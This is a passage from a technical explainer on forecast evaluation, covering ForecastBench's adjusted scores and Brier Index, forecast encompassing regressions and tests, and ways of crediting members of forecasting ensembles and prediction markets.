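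The peer score may have done worse because it depends on who else answers each question, so the same forecast scores lower against stronger forecasters. The simulation is good evidence that the adjustment helps rank forecasters fairly when they answer different questions. But "skill" here means accuracy, so the simulation doesn't test whether the top-ranked forecasters would improve a crowd.

The adjustment fits real forecasts less well. Dominus analysed 423,396 forecasts on ForecastBench's market questions. On questions where the market's squared error was larger, the average forecaster's was larger by only about two-thirds as much. Subtracting the market's full error therefore favours forecasters who get harder questions. The effect could be serious for some comparisons, but it was tiny for the superforecasters. Correcting for their mix of questions changed their adjusted score by 0.0006,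 while their margin over the market was 0.0173.

Since March 2026 the leaderboard has published adjusted scores as a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always answering 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. Murphy notes that the index is technically not strictly proper, although the paper says it is. With a single question, someone who believes 60% would get the highest expected index by reporting 100%. The problem fades as the number of questions grows.

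A larger problem is that the index can move when nothing about the forecaster has changed. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts since 2024 and their margin over the market hadn't changed. Dominus traced the fall to the average difficulty of all the questions, which had risen by 37%. ForecastBench adds this average back before it calculates the index, so values from different dates aren't comparable.

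When two forecasters have answered enough of the same questions, the simplest solution is to compare them on those questions alone. Murphy, who attributes 62% of the variation in performance to question difficulty, did this for a new forecasting system. The system had an index of 73.3 over two sets of questions, against 70.5 for Grok 4.20. But Grok had answered only the first set, which was harder for Murphy's system. On that set, the gap was half as large, at 1.4 points, and could easily have been due to chance.

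### Choosing the zero point

The choice of reference matters little for ranking forecasters, as long as it corrects fairly for the questions each one answered. Metaculus now ranks language models with a score built from head-to-head comparisons. It arbitrarily sets GPT-4o's score to zero, but the order would be the same with any other model at zero. A positive score means only that a model forecasts better than GPT-4o and doesn't show whether it forecasts better than people.

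To learn whether a forecaster beats the crowd, we need a score whose zero is the crowd's combined forecast. The old relative score had this property, and a head-to-head score against the crowd's median has it too. So does ForecastBench's adjusted score on market questions, before the average difficulty goes back in. Anyone who submits the market's own forecast from the day forecasts are due gets exactly zero. (Models that see a price in their prompt see one from ten days earlier, so copying it scores slightly worse.)

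With zero in that place, adding a model with a positive average score to an equal-weight average would have improved the crowd on those questions. This was already clear for the Brier score, and it also holds for the log score because the logarithm is concave.

A model that scores zero or below may still improve the crowd's forecast, as Model A did despite its negative edge. To find out whether it does, we have to put both forecasts into the same calculation and check whether the model's still helps to predict what happened.

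## How do encompassing tests find information that the crowd lacks?

Economists faced this problem in the early 1970s, when they compared large statistical models of the economy with much simpler extrapolations of past data. Nelson (1972), in *The Prediction Performance of the FRB-MIT-PENN Model of the U.S. Economy*, and Granger and Newbold a year later called a forecast conditionally efficient if combining it with a rival forecast could not make it more accurate. *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting* (Clements, 2017) reports that Granger and Newbold thought the large models should have to do more than beat the extrapolations on accuracy, because the models drew on information that an extrapolation could not use.

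Chong and Hendry (1986) named the idea forecast encompassing in *Econometric Evaluation of Linear Macro-Economic Models*. A crowd's forecast encompasses a model's if the best combination of the two gives the model's forecast no weight. Fair and Shiller (1990), in *Comparing Information in Forecasts from Econometric Models*, checked this with a regression, a statistical method that uses the two forecasts to explain the actual outcomes.

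Encompassing tests rely on what Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, call the key property of a good forecast, which is that nobody could have predicted its errors from information available when it was made. If a model's forecasts help to predict the crowd's errors, the crowd missed some information. Diebold and Lopez add that researchers can only test this property against particular pieces of information. A crowd that encompasses one model may therefore still lack information that another model's forecasts contain.

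### Three regressions that can disagree

Clements and Harvey compare three regressions in common use. They differ in how freely they set the weights:

| Weights | Regression |
|---|---|
| Free | outcome = a + b × crowd + g × model + leftover |
| Must sum to one | outcome − crowd = a + g × (model − crowd) + leftover |
| Crowd's weight fixed at one | outcome − crowd = a + g × model + leftover |

In each case a is a constant, g is the model's weight, and the crowd encompasses the model if g is zero. Researchers usually run the test in both directions. In a teaching example with 112 quarters of artificial data, The Economics Network's *Forecast encompassing tests as a means of forecast comparison* finds free weights of 0.85 for the better forecast and 0.01 for the worse one, so the better forecast encompasses the worse one.

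The three regressions can give different results when the crowd is miscalibrated. Suppose a crowd is overconfident, so that events it puts at 90% happen 70% of the time and events it puts at 10% happen 30% of the time. A model with no information forecasts 50% for every event, with slight random variation. If the weights are free, the model's weight, g, is zero. If the weights must sum to one, the model gets a weight of about one-half, because mixing in its 50% forecasts is the only way to make the crowd's forecasts less extreme.

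Now suppose the crowd is too cautious, so that events it puts at 70% happen 90% of the time and events it puts at 30% happen 10%. The model copies the crowd, again with a little random variation. With free weights, the crowd gets a weight of two and the copy gets zero. If the crowd's weight is capped at one, the copy gets a weight of about one, because it is the only other source of the same information.

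All three regressions agree if outcomes rise one for one with the crowd's forecasts. In simulations, Clements and Harvey also found that the regressions agreed when the forecasts made the best use of the information behind them. When the forecasts used it badly, the test with weights summing to one found added information too often, and the test with the first forecast's weight fixed at one found it too rarely.

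Clements and Harvey recommend free weights for this reason, and also because forecasts often come from statistical models fitted to limited data, where errors in fitting can distort the test. When there were twice as many forecasts as observations to fit the models on, tests designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gave them about 14% of the time with weights summing to one, and 8% to 10% of the time with one weight fixed. Tests with free weights were largely unaffected. Fair and Shiller (1988), in *The Informational Content of Ex Ante Forecasts*, had already given a simpler argument for free weights. If both forecasts are just noise, both should get a weight of zero, which is impossible if the weights must sum to one.

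Clements and Harvey applied the free-weight test to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists give the probability that US output will fall. They tested economists who had made at least 60 forecasts. For the next quarter, the survey average encompassed the forecasts of all but one of them. For the quarter a year ahead, the average and each economist's forecasts encompassed each other. The average and the individual forecasts may have contained much the same information, or 60-odd forecasts with few recessions among them may have been too few to show a difference.

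A statistical model that used only the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates did better. It added information to the survey average at both horizons, and for the more distant quarter, the average added no information beyond the model's.

### Testing the weight

An estimated weight above zero could be luck. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1998), in *Tests for Forecast Encompassing*, found that the natural regression test is unreliable when forecast errors don't follow a normal distribution, and errors on yes-or-no questions never do. One of the most widely used alternatives is theirs, and it has four steps:

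1. For each question, multiply the crowd's miss (outcome minus crowd) by the model's disagreement (model minus crowd). The product is positive when the model departed from the crowd in the right direction.
2. Average the products.
3. Divide this average by its standard error, which for unrelated questions is the standard deviation of the products divided by the square root of the number of questions.
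4. Compare the result with the t distribution, a standard table of how large such ratios get by chance. Only a large positive value counts as evidence, because the test assumes that the model's weight can't be negative.

The average product is the numerator of the formula for the best weight, so it is positive exactly when the model should get positive weight. The table below shows the calculations for Model A in the invented four-question example, and its last column gives the values used in a rival test.

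| Question | Outcome minus crowd | Model A minus crowd | Product | Crowd's squared error minus A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.09 | −0.27 |
| 2 | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Average | | | 0.035 | −0.005 |

The average product is 0.035 and its standard error is 0.073, which gives a ratio of 0.48. With four questions, the ratio would have to exceed 2.35 to pass the usual 5% threshold, so A's contribution could easily be luck.

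The last column belongs to the Diebold-Mariano test, which Diebold and Mariano proposed in 1995. It tests whether two forecasters are equally accurate. The steps are the same, but the test averages the difference between the two forecasters' scores instead of the product. For squared errors, the two quantities have an exact relationship:

crowd's squared error − model's squared error = 2 × product − (model − crowd)²

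The final term is never negative, so a model can have a positive average product without being more accurate than the crowd. If the pattern in the table repeated ten times, for a total of 40 questions, the encompassing ratio would be 1.74, just above the threshold of 1.68. The Diebold-Mariano ratio would be −0.14, far from significant in either direction. We would conclude that A adds information to the crowd, but we would have no sign that the two differ in accuracy.

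The four-step test assumes weights that sum to one, so it can give the wrong result when the crowd is miscalibrated. Clements and Harvey's version drops that assumption and changes only the first step. It regresses the outcomes on the crowd's forecasts, separately regresses the model's forecasts on the crowd's, and multiplies the residuals from the two regressions.

Economic forecasts raise a further difficulty because they overlap in time. If someone forecasts six months ahead every month, one surprise will spoil several forecasts in a row. The usual standard error allows for this by adding estimates of how strongly neighbouring products move together. With little data, the resulting variance estimate can be negative, and then the test ratio can't be calculated. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*,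 simulated forecasts six steps ahead and got negative estimates about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and over 40% with eight. They recommend a different estimate that is always positive.

### When one model contains the other

The usual thresholds can fail when one forecasting model is an extended version of the other. Suppose an economist predicts inflation from past inflation, then adds factory output as a second input. If factory output is useless, the two models become identical once there is enough data to fit them precisely. Every product is then zero, so the average product and its standard error are both zero. *Evaluating Direct Multi-Step Forecasts* (Clark and McCracken, 2001) shows that with real, limited data, the ratio of the two doesn't follow the usual distribution.

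They correct for this with a bootstrap, simulating many datasets in which the extra input has no value and recording how large the ratio gets by chance. This worked reasonably well for all the tests they tried. Pitarakis (2023), in *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test*, instead rearranges the calculation so that the standard normal distribution applies again.

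Separate models can also cause trouble. *Encompassing Tests When No Model Is Encompassing* (West, 2000) studied pairs of fitted models that each had something to add to the other. In one calculation, intervals that should have contained the true weight 95% of the time did so only 65% of the time. These problems concern models that a researcher has fitted to data, so they matter less for someone who takes market prices and a language model's answers as they stand and only wants to know whether those answers add to those prices.

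### A version for probabilities

With free weights, a weighted sum of probabilities can fall below 0 or rise above 1. Logistic regression avoids this by combining log-odds:

log-odds of the event = a + b × crowd's log-odds + g × model's log-odds

A computer finds the values of a, b and g that give the best average log score on the outcomes. Suppose they are 0, 0.9 and 0.2. A market price of 60% has log-odds of 0.405, and a model's forecast of 80% has log-odds of 1.386. The combined log-odds are 0.9 × 0.405 + 0.2 × 1.386 = 0.642, or a probability of about 65.5%.

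These weights add up to 1.1, and they don't have to add up to one. In the earlier example of two people with independent evidence, the right weights are one and one. A forecast of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds, so researchers have to replace it with a slightly less extreme value. Vaticinus Research used limits of 0.001 and 0.999.

### Why near-copies make the weight unstable

The model's weight g is a poor measure of how much the model adds. Suppose the model in the example looks at the price and moves halfway towards it in log-odds, from 80% to 71%. If it always does this, anyone who knows the price can work out the original forecast, so no information is lost. The best weight on the price falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and the model's weight doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, but the combined forecast is still 65.5% and the model contributes exactly as much as before.

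The weight is also hard to estimate for a near-copy such as Model B, because only the questions on which it differs from the crowd help separate the two forecasts' contributions. If the crowd's and the model's log-odds have a correlation of 0.99, the standard error of g is about seven times as large as it would be with no correlation, and at 0.999 it is about 22 times as large. Clemen and Winkler (1986) pointed out that economic forecasts are often highly correlated.

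Fair and Shiller encountered this problem with two commercial forecasting firms, Data Resources Incorporated and Wharton Economic Forecasting Associates. Each firm's forecasts clearly added information to those of simple statistical models. But when Fair and Shiller put both firms into one regression, they could not distinguish either firm's weight from zero. A reader who looked at only one of those weights might have concluded that the firm's forecasts were worthless.

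Weights estimated for individual language models are no more dependable. Vaticinus Research ranked models on ForecastBench by their weights on a random half of the questions and then on the other half. The rank correlation between halves averaged 0.22, compared with 0.87 when models were ranked by Brier score.

### Incremental log-likelihood

It is safer to compare how well two regressions fit. One explains the outcomes by the crowd's log-odds alone, and the other adds the model's. The log-likelihood of a regression is the sum of the log scores of its fitted probabilities, and the incremental log-likelihood is the improvement per question:

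incremental log-likelihood = (log-likelihood with crowd and model − log-likelihood with crowd alone) / N

N is the number of questions. A gain of 0.01 nats means the fitted probability of the actual outcome rises by about 1% on a typical question, for example from 60% to 60.6%. The gain stays the same if the model's forecasts move halfway to the price, because the regression can adjust its weights to produce the same probabilities.

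The measure is biased upwards. Adding any forecast to a regression, even random numbers, improves the fit because the regression also fits chance patterns in the data. For a useless model, 2N times the gain approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, where N is the number of questions. That distribution has a mean of 1, so the average gain is about 1/(2N), or 0.010 nats with 50 questions and 0.002 with 250.

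Researchers can correct the upward bias in the raw gain by subtracting 1/(2N), and they need to do so before comparing groups that answered different numbers of questions. In Vaticinus Research's study of language models, this bias made up about three-quarters of the average raw gain.

Subtracting the average bias doesn't remove the luck in any single result. With 50 questions, about one useless model in 20 will show a raw gain above 0.038 nats. Rankings of individual models by incremental log-likelihood were even less repeatable than rankings by weight, with a correlation of 0.09 between halves. Vaticinus Research therefore uses the measure only for large groups of forecasts.

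### Held-out questions and related questions

Another way to remove the bias is to fit both regressions on half of the questions, score their predictions on the other half, then swap the halves and average the scores. Chance patterns in the first half won't improve predictions on the second. A useless model now tends to score slightly below zero, because its estimated weight adds noise to the predictions. The regression with the crowd alone is a special case of the regression with both the crowd and the model, so Clark and McCracken's warning about thresholds applies.

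The method needs many questions answered by each forecaster. Vaticinus Research could use it for language models, which had answered about 250 questions each, but not for individual superforecasters, who had answered about 28 each.

Related questions must also go into the same half. "Will the ceasefire hold until June?" and "Will the ceasefire hold until July?" usually have the same answer, so if they are split up, the half used to fit the regression already contains the result that the regression is supposed to predict in the other half.

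Related questions also distort standard errors. The Bridgewater team's 1,610 questions came from only 322 markets. If the products from one market had a correlation of 0.8, the 1,610 questions would carry about as much information as 380 unrelated ones, and the true standard error would be about twice the one calculated as if the questions were unrelated. Researchers correct for this by clustering, which treats each market or event as a single unit when calculating the standard error. A bootstrap can do the same by drawing whole clusters at random instead of single forecasts.

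### What a positive weight can mean

A weight that passes all these tests shows that the model's forecasts help predict outcomes even when we already know the crowd's forecasts. It doesn't show that the model has better judgment, because the weight could be positive for at least three other reasons.

The crowd may be miscalibrated. Clements gives an example from Bates and Granger with two forecasts of the output of gas, electricity and water suppliers from 1950 to 1965, one extending a straight line and the other an exponential curve. The exponential forecasts were much more accurate, with squared errors that added up to 84.4. Combining the two, with a weight of 0.16 on the straight line, reduced the total to 78.8, so the straight line seemed to add something.

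But the exponential forecasts had usually been too high and the straight-line forecasts too low. When researchers corrected each forecast for its average past error, the exponential forecasts alone reached 77.0, better than the earlier combination, and the best weight on the straight-line forecasts became −0.22. The straight-line forecasts had helped only by offsetting a bias that anyone with the past errors could have corrected.

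Logistic regression fits both a constant and a weight for the crowd, so it already corrects a crowd that is consistently too high, too low, too bold or too cautious. It doesn't correct a crowd's price that is accurate for most events but too high for long shots, so a model that copied the price and lowered the smallest probabilities would get a positive weight.

Researchers can control for this by recalibrating the crowd on other questions before testing the model, as they would with a crowd that needs extremizing. This takes a lot of data. When Vaticinus Research recalibrated prices using one round of questions, the apparent contribution of language models rose from almost nothing to 0.05 nats. The recalibration had probably damaged the prices, so the models appeared to add information that the original prices already contained.

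The model may also have seen later news than the crowd. Fair and Shiller compared the two commercial firms with a survey of economists run by the American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the survey dominated, and each firm got a negative weight when combined with it. But the firms had forecast near the start of the quarter, and the survey took place in the middle. For forecasts four quarters ahead, where a few weeks of news should matter less, Data Resources added information to the survey.

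Fair and Shiller suggest that the firms' forecasts got negative weights because only some of the economists in the survey had used the latest news. The weights don't mean that the forecasts were bad. If a third of the economists had used the news, the best combination would be three times the survey's forecast minus twice the firm's. The survey would have included the new information at a third of its proper strength, so tripling its forecast would count that information in full. Subtracting twice the firm's forecast would then leave the older information counted once.

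Researchers can match the dates of the two forecasts so that the model doesn't benefit from later news. A stricter version uses a crowd forecast made slightly after the model's. If the model still adds information, later news can't be the reason. With language models, researchers also have to make sure that neither the training data nor the search results contain the answer.

Finally, the regression may be misspecified, meaning that it describes the crowd's forecasts too crudely. Suppose a market prices every event at 60%, but the sports events happen 50% of the time and the political ones 70%. A model that can only distinguish sports from politics will get a positive weight. Adding a separate constant for each topic removes that weight. Researchers can also apply a fixed formula to the price and run the result through the same regression as if it were a forecast. If it appears to add as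 much as the model does, the model's weight is little evidence that the model has information the crowd lacks.

Clements and Harvey describe a subtler case, in which the crowd overlooks a relevant fact that is correlated with the evidence it does use. A model whose evidence overlaps with the crowd's can then improve the combined forecast, even if the model's evidence is unrelated to the overlooked fact. The improvement is real, but the model doesn't supply the missing fact. Adding that fact to the regression would reveal this, though a researcher would first have to identify it.

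## How should credit be divided among the members of an ensemble?

An encompassing test compares two forecasts, usually a model's and a crowd's. But an ensemble can have many members, and its organiser may want to know what each is worth, either to decide which to keep or to divide a prize among them. These two purposes need different calculations, whose results can differ even on whether a member helped or harmed the ensemble.

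### Removing one member at a time

The simplest calculation is leave-one-out importance, which is the ensemble's score with a member minus its score without that member. A positive number means that the member improves the ensemble. (Squared errors get a minus sign first, so that higher is better.)

Suppose three models estimate a quantity whose true value is 0. A and B both say 1, C says −1, and the ensemble is their mean. Each model alone has a squared error of 1, so all three are equally accurate. Their mean is 1/3, with a squared error of 0.11. Without A, the squared error falls to 0, so A's importance is −0.11, and so is B's. Without C, the squared error rises to 1, so C's importance is +0.89.

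Dropping only A or only B removes the whole error, but dropping both leaves C alone, with a squared error of 1, so these figures don't justify dropping both. Leave-one-out importance measures the effect of removing one member from the current ensemble, and the figures for different members can't be added together.

For ensembles that take a plain mean, Kim and colleagues split a model's importance into four parts. Importance rises when the model's own errors are small, when the other models' errors are large, when its errors offset theirs, and when the other models' errors resemble one another. On any single question, adding an nth model improves the mean if the new model's error is smaller than that of the others' mean and in the same direction, or less than 2n − 1 times as large and in the opposite direction. For example, if the mean of nine models is 10 too low, adding a tenth model that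 is 180 too high still improves it.

In late November 2021, nine COVID-19 models forecast deaths in Massachusetts for the week ending on Christmas Day. The least accurate, CovidAnalytics-DELPHI, was the most valuable to the ensemble. Kim and colleagues graded the models with the weighted interval score, which extends the absolute error to forecasts that give a range of possible values (lower is better). DELPHI scored 123, against 20 for Karlen-pypm and 39 for UMass-MechBayes. But DELPHI's forecast was too high, and without it the ensemble's central forecast would have been even further below the actual number of deaths. Nobody could have known in advance that this overestimate would be useful, so one such week is a poor reason to keep a model.

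A forecast can also be valuable because it is too uncertain. Kim and colleagues simulated outcomes with a standard deviation of 1 and two overconfident models that put it at 0.5 and 0.7. A third model was badly underconfident, at 1.8, but it brought the ensemble's average to exactly 1. The third model was the most valuable of the three when its standard deviation was anywhere from 0.7 to about 2.4.

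### The Shapley value

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a different way to divide a group's earnings in 1953. Imagine that the members arrive one at a time, and that each receives the change in the group's value when they join. The Shapley value is a member's average receipt over all possible orders of arrival. For member i of a group of n,

Shapley value = sum over every group S without i of [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

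Here s is the number of members in S, and v is the value of a group, such as the score of its combined forecast. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. It gives every group size the same total weight.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the members' shares add up to the value of the full group minus the value of an empty one.
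- Symmetry: two members who would add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Null member: a member who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: dividing the credit for each question separately and adding up the shares gives the same result as dividing the total.

Ensembles pose a problem for this definition, because an ensemble with no members makes no forecast and so has no score. Kim and colleagues deal with this by leaving out the empty group and giving equal weight to each remaining group size. The result is the same as averaging over only those orders in which the member doesn't arrive first. With A, B and C there are six orders:

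| Order of arrival | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | first | 0 | +0.89 |
| A, C, B | first | −0.11 | +1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | first | +0.89 |
| B, C, A | −0.11 | first | +1 |
| C, A, B | +1 | −0.11 | first |
| C, B, A | −0.11 | +1 | first |
| Average | +0.19 | +0.19 | +0.94 |

The modified value breaks the efficiency axiom. The three averages add up to 1.33, but the ensemble's squared error is only 0.89 below that of its average member. In general, the total is n/(n − 1) times the ensemble's gain over its average member, so multiplying each value by (n − 1)/n divides that gain exactly among the members. Here, A and B each get 0.13 and C gets 0.63.

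Kim and colleagues suggest that future work could instead use a naive forecast in place of the empty ensemble, which would restore the original formula. The choice of naive forecast would not affect the members' ranking, because changing it would shift all their values by the same amount.

### Keeping a member and rewarding a member

Model A has a leave-one-out importance of −0.11 and a modified Shapley value of +0.19, and both are correct. An organiser who already has B and C should leave A out, because adding it raises the squared error from 0 to 0.11. But if the organiser has to divide a prize among all three, it would be strange to fine both A and B when one of them is needed to offset C's error. Either could do this, so the Shapley value splits the credit between them.

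The symmetry axiom requires this equal treatment even if B copied A. Suppose the ensemble starts with only A and C, each with a modified Shapley value of 1. When B joins, the ensemble becomes less accurate, A's value falls from 1 to 0.19, and B also gets 0.19. A positive Shapley value therefore does not show that a model improves the ensemble people actually use.

Leave-one-out importance, with the whole crowd kept together, is better than the Shapley value for measuring whether an AI model adds anything to a human crowd. If each person counts as a separate member, the Shapley value also credits the model for improving groups of two or three people. Such small groups are easy to improve, and knowing that the model improves them is of very little use to the organiser of a large crowd.

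### Evidence from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub

The Massachusetts example comes from a much larger study, which Kim and colleagues released as a preprint in 2024 and published in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2026. They started with 56 individual models on the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub and chose the ten that had submitted more than 90% of the possible forecasts of deaths. The forecasts covered all 50 states, one to four weeks ahead, over 109 weeks from November 2020 to November 2022. The ensemble gave every model equal weight.

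Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate models were mostly also the more important ones. Across the ten models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the modified Shapley value and 0.82 with leave-one-out importance. Ten models is a small sample, but the correlations would still be about 0.91 and 0.81 without PSI-DRAFT, the least accurate model.

The correlation is probably higher for the Shapley measure because it includes small ensembles, in which each model's own forecast has a lot of weight. The two importance measures ranked the models similarly (correlation 0.97) but often differed on whether a model helped at all. Leave-one-out importance was lower than Shapley importance for nine of the ten models, since it is harder to improve an ensemble that already has nine members than one with two or three.

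The table lists every model whose importance was positive by one measure and negative by the other. It also shows how much the results depend on how missing forecasts are handled. When a model had not submitted a forecast, the main analysis gave it the worst score of any model, while an alternative analysis ignored the missing forecast.

| Model | Shapley, gaps get the worst score | Leave-one-out, gaps get the worst score | Shapley, gaps ignored | Leave-one-out, gaps ignored |
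|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOBS-GLEAM_COVID | 1.06 | −0.21 | 1.74 | 0.10 |
| RobertWalraven-ESG | 0.94 | −0.09 | 1.44 | 0.12 |
| COVIDhub-baseline | 0.10 | −0.62 | 0.10 | −0.62 |
| UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM | −0.13 | −0.70 | 0.37 | −0.46 |

Only the hub's baseline, a simple reference forecast, changes sign under both treatments. The MOBS and Walraven models appeared to harm the full ensemble because of the penalty for missing forecasts.

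The penalty also undermines one of the study's examples. Kim and colleagues point out that Karlen-pypm was more important than BPagano-RtDriven despite being less accurate, scoring 41.2 against 40.2 (lower is better). But Karlen-pypm submitted only 94% of its forecasts, while BPagano-RtDriven submitted all of them. If missing forecasts are ignored, Karlen-pypm scores 33.1 and is clearly the most accurate model, so its importance is unsurprising.

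A comparison between USC-SI_kJalpha and MOBS-GLEAM_COVID is more robust. Under both treatments, the USC model was less accurate but had higher leave-one-out importance.

When there are few tasks, how a single missing forecast is handled can change the sign of a model's average importance. To demonstrate their software, Kim and colleagues took three flu models and four forecasting tasks and deleted two of the forecasts. PSI-DICE, which lost one forecast, had an average leave-one-out importance of +37 over its three remaining tasks. Giving it the worst importance of any model on the fourth task reduced the average to −18. The missing forecast was for Texas, where hospital admissions were high and all errors were large, so this task outweighed the other three.

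The same thing happens in real data, because importance is measured in deaths or admissions. In Massachusetts in 2021, the variance of the nine models' importance was 0.03 in the calmest week and 387 in the most turbulent, so a few turbulent weeks can determine a model's average importance.

The study's results also apply only to equally weighted ensembles, since a model that worsens a plain average can still improve an ensemble with learned weights.

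The Shapley calculation also takes a lot of computation. With n models there are about 2ⁿ possible ensembles, roughly a thousand for ten models and a million for twenty. With more than 12 models, Kim and colleagues needed over 20 minutes on a recent Apple computer for just five forecasting tasks. Leave-one-out importance requires only n + 1 ensembles. For large groups, an organiser can estimate the Shapley value from a random sample of the orders in which models could join the ensemble.

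Anyone who uses their software should also check how it weights the groups. By default, its all-subsets calculation gives every group the same weight, unlike Shapley's rule. With ten models, a model's contribution to the group of all nine others then gets a weight of 1/511, compared with 1/9 under Shapley's rule. Middle-sized groups dominate the result because there are so many of them.

### Paying for each change to a price

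A market can divide the credit as the forecasts come in. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed a way of doing this called a market scoring rule. An ordinary betting market fails when only one person knows anything about a question, because nobody will bet against her. Scoring people separately works in that case, but when several people answer, someone still has to combine their conflicting forecasts. Under a market scoring rule there is always one current probability, which anyone can change. When the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of her new probability minus the score of the one she replaced. With the log score, this is

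payment = b × ln(new probability of what happened / old probability of what happened)

where b is a constant that sets the size of the stakes.

Suppose b is 1 and the sponsor starts the market at 50%. One trader raises the probability to 70%, a second raises it to 80%, and the event happens. The first trader earns ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.34 and the second earns ln(0.8/0.7) = 0.13. If the event doesn't happen, the first loses 0.51 and the second loses 0.41.

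The prices in between cancel out, so the total payment depends only on the first and last probabilities. Hanson (2007) stresses in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that extra traders therefore cost the sponsor nothing. In this market, the sponsor can lose at most ln 2, or about 0.69, however many people trade. A trader who repeats the current price earns zero, whereas a forecaster who copies can earn a positive peer score.

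Each payment is a marginal contribution, as in the Shapley calculation, but calculated only for the order in which the traders actually arrived. The payments add up to the total improvement, so the rule is efficient in Shapley's sense. It isn't symmetric, because two traders with the same evidence can earn very different amounts.

How much the order matters depends on how the traders' evidence fits together. Take three cases in which an event starts at 50% and two traders each have one piece of evidence:

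- Same evidence: both have the same piece, which justifies a forecast of either 70% or 30%.
- Independent evidence: each has her own piece of that strength, and the two are independent given the outcome.
- Two coins: each has seen one of two tossed coins, and the event is that the coins landed differently.

The table gives the expected improvement in log score, in nats, if each trader openly states her evidence when she trades.

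| Case | First trader | Second trader | Leave-one-out importance of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same evidence | 0.082 | 0 | 0 | 0.041 |
| Independent evidence | 0.082 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.076 |
| Two coins | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.347 |

When both traders have the same evidence, the first to trade earns everything. Leave-one-out importance gives neither of them any credit, since the other would have supplied the evidence anyway. In the coin example, the first trader earns nothing because one coin alone is useless. The leave-one-out figures add up to 1.39, twice the actual improvement, since removing either trader eliminates the whole improvement. Like the traders' earnings, the Shapley values add up to the actual improvement in every case, but they don't depend on who traded first.

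*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) defines these patterns in general terms. Pieces of evidence are substitutes if each is worth less once the others are known, and complements if each is worth more. For predicting rain, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are probably substitutes. Temperature and dew point tend to be complements, because rain is likely when the two are close together and neither is very informative alone. The classification also depends on how forecasts are scored. Apart from trivial cases, Chen and Waggoner found no pieces of evidence that are substitutes for every kind of decision.

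Traders who can choose when to trade will time their trades to earn more credit. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) describes a market with a log score in which Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again. If their pieces of evidence are substitutes, Alice does best to reveal hers at once, before Bob's trade makes it less valuable. If they are complements, she does best to wait until Bob has revealed his.

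Chen and Waggoner prove that the same holds for any number of traders under a stricter definition of substitutes and complements. Everyone rushes with substitutes and delays as long as possible with complements.

Their proof assumes that traders can work out one another's evidence from the price, but they can't in the coin example. After the first trader has seen a coin, her honest forecast is still 50%, so a trader who sees only the price learns nothing from it. Unless they talk, the price stays at 50%, even though together they know the answer.

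A model's earnings in such a market therefore depend on when it trades as well as on the information it has. If language models and human traders mostly use the same news, their evidence will mostly be substitutes, and a model will earn less if it trades after the humans than if it trades before them. The earnings of a model that trades after the humans are still the right measure of what it added to the human price.

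### Weighting a crowd by contribution

Budescu and Chen used leave-one-out importance to improve a crowd's forecasts. They calculated each person's average contribution on past questions, dropped everyone whose contribution was zero or negative, and weighted the rest in proportion to their contributions. They argue that contribution is more informative than accuracy because people's forecasts are so similar. Nearly everyone does well on easy questions and badly on surprising ones, so accuracy is a poor measure of who knew more. People get high contribution scores by being right when most of the crowd is wrong.

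They tested the method on a public website where 1,233 volunteers had forecast 104 current events. Of the 420 people who had answered at least ten questions, 220 made positive contributions. Converted to the Brier score (lower is better), the results on questions held out one at a time were:

| Crowd | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Positive contributors, weighted by contribution | 0.117 |
| Positive contributors, equal weights | 0.135 |
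| All 420 people, equal weights | 0.163 |
| Top 220 people, weighted by past accuracy | 0.199 |
| All 420 people, weighted by past accuracy | 0.227 |

More than half of the improvement came from choosing whom to include. The results for accuracy weights look suspiciously bad, because giving more weight to accurate people seldom makes a crowd so much worse than its simple average. The comparison with equal weights is more convincing.

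Holding out one question at a time also lets later questions influence the weights for earlier ones. Budescu and Chen therefore ran a stricter test on 90 new questions, setting the weights using only questions that had already resolved. The weighted crowd scored 0.121 against 0.164 for the plain mean and did better on 71 of the 90 questions, but it did worse on the 16 about the economy. On the original questions, weighting closed 28% of the gap to a perfect score under the Brier score but only 7% under a log score.

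A second study used 13 years of economists' forecasts from a European Central Bank survey. For inflation, the weighted crowd scored 61.0 on a scale from 0 to 100, against 57.9 for the plain mean and 57.2 for a forecaster who considered every outcome equally likely. For economic growth, the weighted crowd and the plain mean both did worse than that uninformed forecaster, and weighting can't supply knowledge that nobody in the crowd has.

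The inflation forecasts also include human counterparts to Model A. Of 76 economists who had made at least ten forecasts, 15 were less accurate on average than the uninformed forecaster but still contributed positively on average. Many of them were useful only in certain periods. One started badly and improved, while another started well and got worse.

Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied the method to a multi-year geopolitical forecasting tournament. Slides from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited forecasters for such tournaments, describe the weights as robust to dishonest forecasters.

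The method does stop one kind of copying. Someone who always submits the mean of the others' forecasts contributes nothing, so she gets no weight.

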